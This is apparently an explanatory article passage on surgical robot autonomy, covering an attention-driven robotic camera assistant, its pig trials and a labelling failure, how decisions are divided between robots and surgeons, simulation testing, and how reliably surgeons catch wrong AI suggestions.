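For the second part, the team tracked senior surgeons' eyes during simulated operations and while they watched videos of real ones. The surgeons looked close to the tips of clip appliers and scissors but paid much less attention to forceps that were only holding tissue. The target mattered too. When a suction tool was holding back a vessel or similar tube, their gaze stayed less than half as far from its tip as when it was holding back fatty tissue. While exposing and cutting the kidney's main vessels, they kept returning to those vessels even as the instruments changed. The framework combines these patterns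 using Bayes' rule:

p(location | actions, stage) ∝ p(actions | location) × p(location | stage)

The first term on the right gives more weight to places where important actions are happening, and the second gives more weight to places that matter at this stage of the operation. The peak of the result is the system's best estimate of where the surgeon is looking.

The third part decides whether to move the camera there:

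value = improvement in the view × expected trend − cost of moving

The trend term lowers the value of moving the view if the surgeon's attention will probably return to the center soon. The robot moves the view only when that value is higher than the value of waiting. It keeps the target tightly centered during risky cutting and holds the view steady during broader work, such as clearing blood from several places.

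Each part helped in simulated gallbladder operations, in which one expert surgeon did five runs with each version. A simpler rule moved the camera an average of 23.8 times per run in response to irrelevant parts of the scene. Adding attention to actions reduced this to 9.4, and adding the stage reduced it to 1.0. The full version made slightly more of these errors (1.6) but reduced redundant small adjustments from 4.6 to 0.4. The comparison did not include a policy trained by behavior cloning, so it doesn't show that writing decisions down works better than copying them.

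Gao and colleagues then used the system in two complete kidney removals on live pigs. A surgeon with 27 years' experience took 16.2 minutes, and the camera ran without human help for 90.8% of that time. A surgeon with five years' experience took 35.4 minutes, and the camera ran without human help for 76.6% of that time. A third operation, in which a human assistant held the camera, took 21.0 minutes.

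The researchers compare those 21.0 minutes with an average of 25.8 for the two robot-assisted operations and call the increase modest. But the human-assisted operation was on the second pig, and the robot-assisted operation on that pig's other kidney took about 70% longer. One operation of each kind is too few to tell how much of that difference came from the robot. The robot held the view steadier in the short segments the team compared, and the surgeons reported less mental and physical effort with it.

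In the second pig, the bowel swelled until it looked like connective tissue, which the training labels had merged with the omentum, a sheet of fat in the abdomen. When the surgeon used an ultrasonic scalpel to steady the bowel, the system classified this as dissecting omentum and moved the camera closer. The camera occasionally touched the bowel and its lens got dirty, so a person had to step in. No tissue was injured.

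The researchers could identify this mistake because the system had output a label for what was happening. A behavior-cloned policy would have moved the camera without one. But people had supplied the categories, and a category that merged two kinds of tissue caused the error. The team says that experts must still describe their knowledge by hand for each new procedure, and Sullivan's results suggest that they will leave out a good deal. Eye tracking recovers some of what surgeons don't mention, but it records where they looked, not what they concluded.

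### Who decides what

The camera assistant never decides what to cut. Most current developers divide the work in a similar way, leaving the riskiest decisions with a person, though the robot's share varies widely:

| System | What the robot decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid under remote control | Little or nothing | The operation and the movements |
| Camera assistant | Where to point the camera and when | Everything about the operation itself |
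| Bowel assistant | How to grasp and pull, and when to start pulling | Which piece of bowel to grasp |
| Rabbit appendectomy | Movements and cutting current within a phase | Which phase comes next |
| SRT-H | Which task comes next, how to do it and how to correct it | Whether the anatomy is ready for clipping |

*Fellows Participate in First Teleoperated Humanoid Robot Surgery* (2026), from the American College of Surgeons, describes how researchers at the University of California San Diego removed a pig's gallbladder using humanoid robots under human control. In the case of SRT-H, people finished the dissection before the robot started, and Krieger expects a surgeon to supervise the robot throughout.

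Giving a robot more decisions to make changes how researchers have to test it, Johns Hopkins computer scientist Mathias Unberath explained at a conference (Health Data Management, *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms*, 2026). Some robots used in eye and bone surgery follow a precise plan, so engineers can judge them largely by how accurately and consistently they follow it. If a robot chooses its own next action, researchers also have to test it across the range of anatomy, situations and rooms in which it will make those choices.

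Unberath's team builds a 3D copy of an operating room from recordings of a real one. They can then move objects, change the robot's viewpoint and repeat a task many times without interrupting patient care. They used the copy to test a humanoid that clears away bottles and other objects after an operation, then ran a selected version of the software on a real robot in a mock operating room.

Surgery is much harder to simulate than clearing a room, because tissue bleeds and tears. The same approach could still be useful for testing judgment. Researchers could use a simulator to show a robot hundreds of gallbladders with crossed or hidden tubes, which they can't order from a supplier of pig organs. Surgeons would need to say what the right decision was in each case, which is the information missing from the ImitateCholec recordings.

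Leaving the decisions to a supervising surgeon is safe only if the surgeon catches the robot's mistakes. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which an AI system suggested to 19 surgeons where to make an incision. The surgeons accepted 76.9% of the correct suggestions, but also 43 of the 71 incorrect ones (60.6%). At those rates, if a robot proposed 100 incisions and five were wrong, the surgeons would accept three of the wrong ones and reject about 22 of the 95 correct ones.

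Surgeons in a real operation might be more careful than in an experiment, and they would know the patient. But a moving robot gives them less time to react. The standard demonstrations in the gallbladder data last only about four seconds, so a surgeon who notices the wrong tube halfway through a clip placement has perhaps two seconds to intervene. The robot would be safer if it stopped before each clip and cut and waited for approval, much like the pause that SAGES recommends. Even then, the surgeon would have to take a fresh look at the anatomy instead of just agreeing with the robot.

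### Whether the robot understands the procedure

Krieger claimed that SRT-H can "truly understand surgical procedures." Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* quotes him as saying that this brings the field closer to robots that can work in the "messy, unpredictable reality of actual patient care." However, the training data leave out most of what makes patient care messy and unpredictable.

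The Robot Report describes SRT-H as a system that adapts to individual anatomy, makes decisions as it works and corrects itself. Within the clipping stage, it did all of this on eight organs it had never seen. Jeff Jopling, a Johns Hopkins surgeon on the project, compared it with surgical residents, who "often master different parts of an operation at different rates," as quoted in Tomorrow's World Today.

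The comparison with a resident is stronger than it first appears, because an attending surgeon may well expose the duct and the artery, confirm the critical view, and then let a resident place the clips. The resident still learns something about surgery, even though the attending made the hardest decision. On this argument, the Johns Hopkins team has taught its robot one part of the operation and can add the others later, including the judgment about when to clip.

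Some of the parts needed for this already exist. The trial on Syfrah includes two AI systems that assess gallbladder surgery from images. One colors the safe and unsafe areas for dissection, and the other gives written feedback on the three criteria for the critical view. A team could use a system like these to control whether SRT-H may start clipping, but it would have to be much more reliable than a general AI commentary. STITCHES lists a 2026 study in which better prompts made an AI's narration of gallbladder surgery sound more like a surgeon's but did not make its safety checks reliable.

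A separate checker could make the whole system safer by supplying judgment that the robot hadn't learned from the demonstrations. But it wouldn't support the claim that the robot had come to understand the procedure by copying recorded movements. Unlike SRT-H, even a resident who has placed only a few clips has studied anatomy and knows why cutting the common bile duct is a disaster. The resident might object if the attending had exposed the wrong tube.

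Researchers could test SRT-H for the same ability by giving it organs that a surgeon had only partly dissected, so that fat still hid the artery, and some of the abnormal organs that the team normally sets aside. They would count how often the robot clipped. No demonstration shows an operator declining to clip, so if the robot held back on these organs but still clipped normal ones, that would be strong evidence for Krieger's claim.
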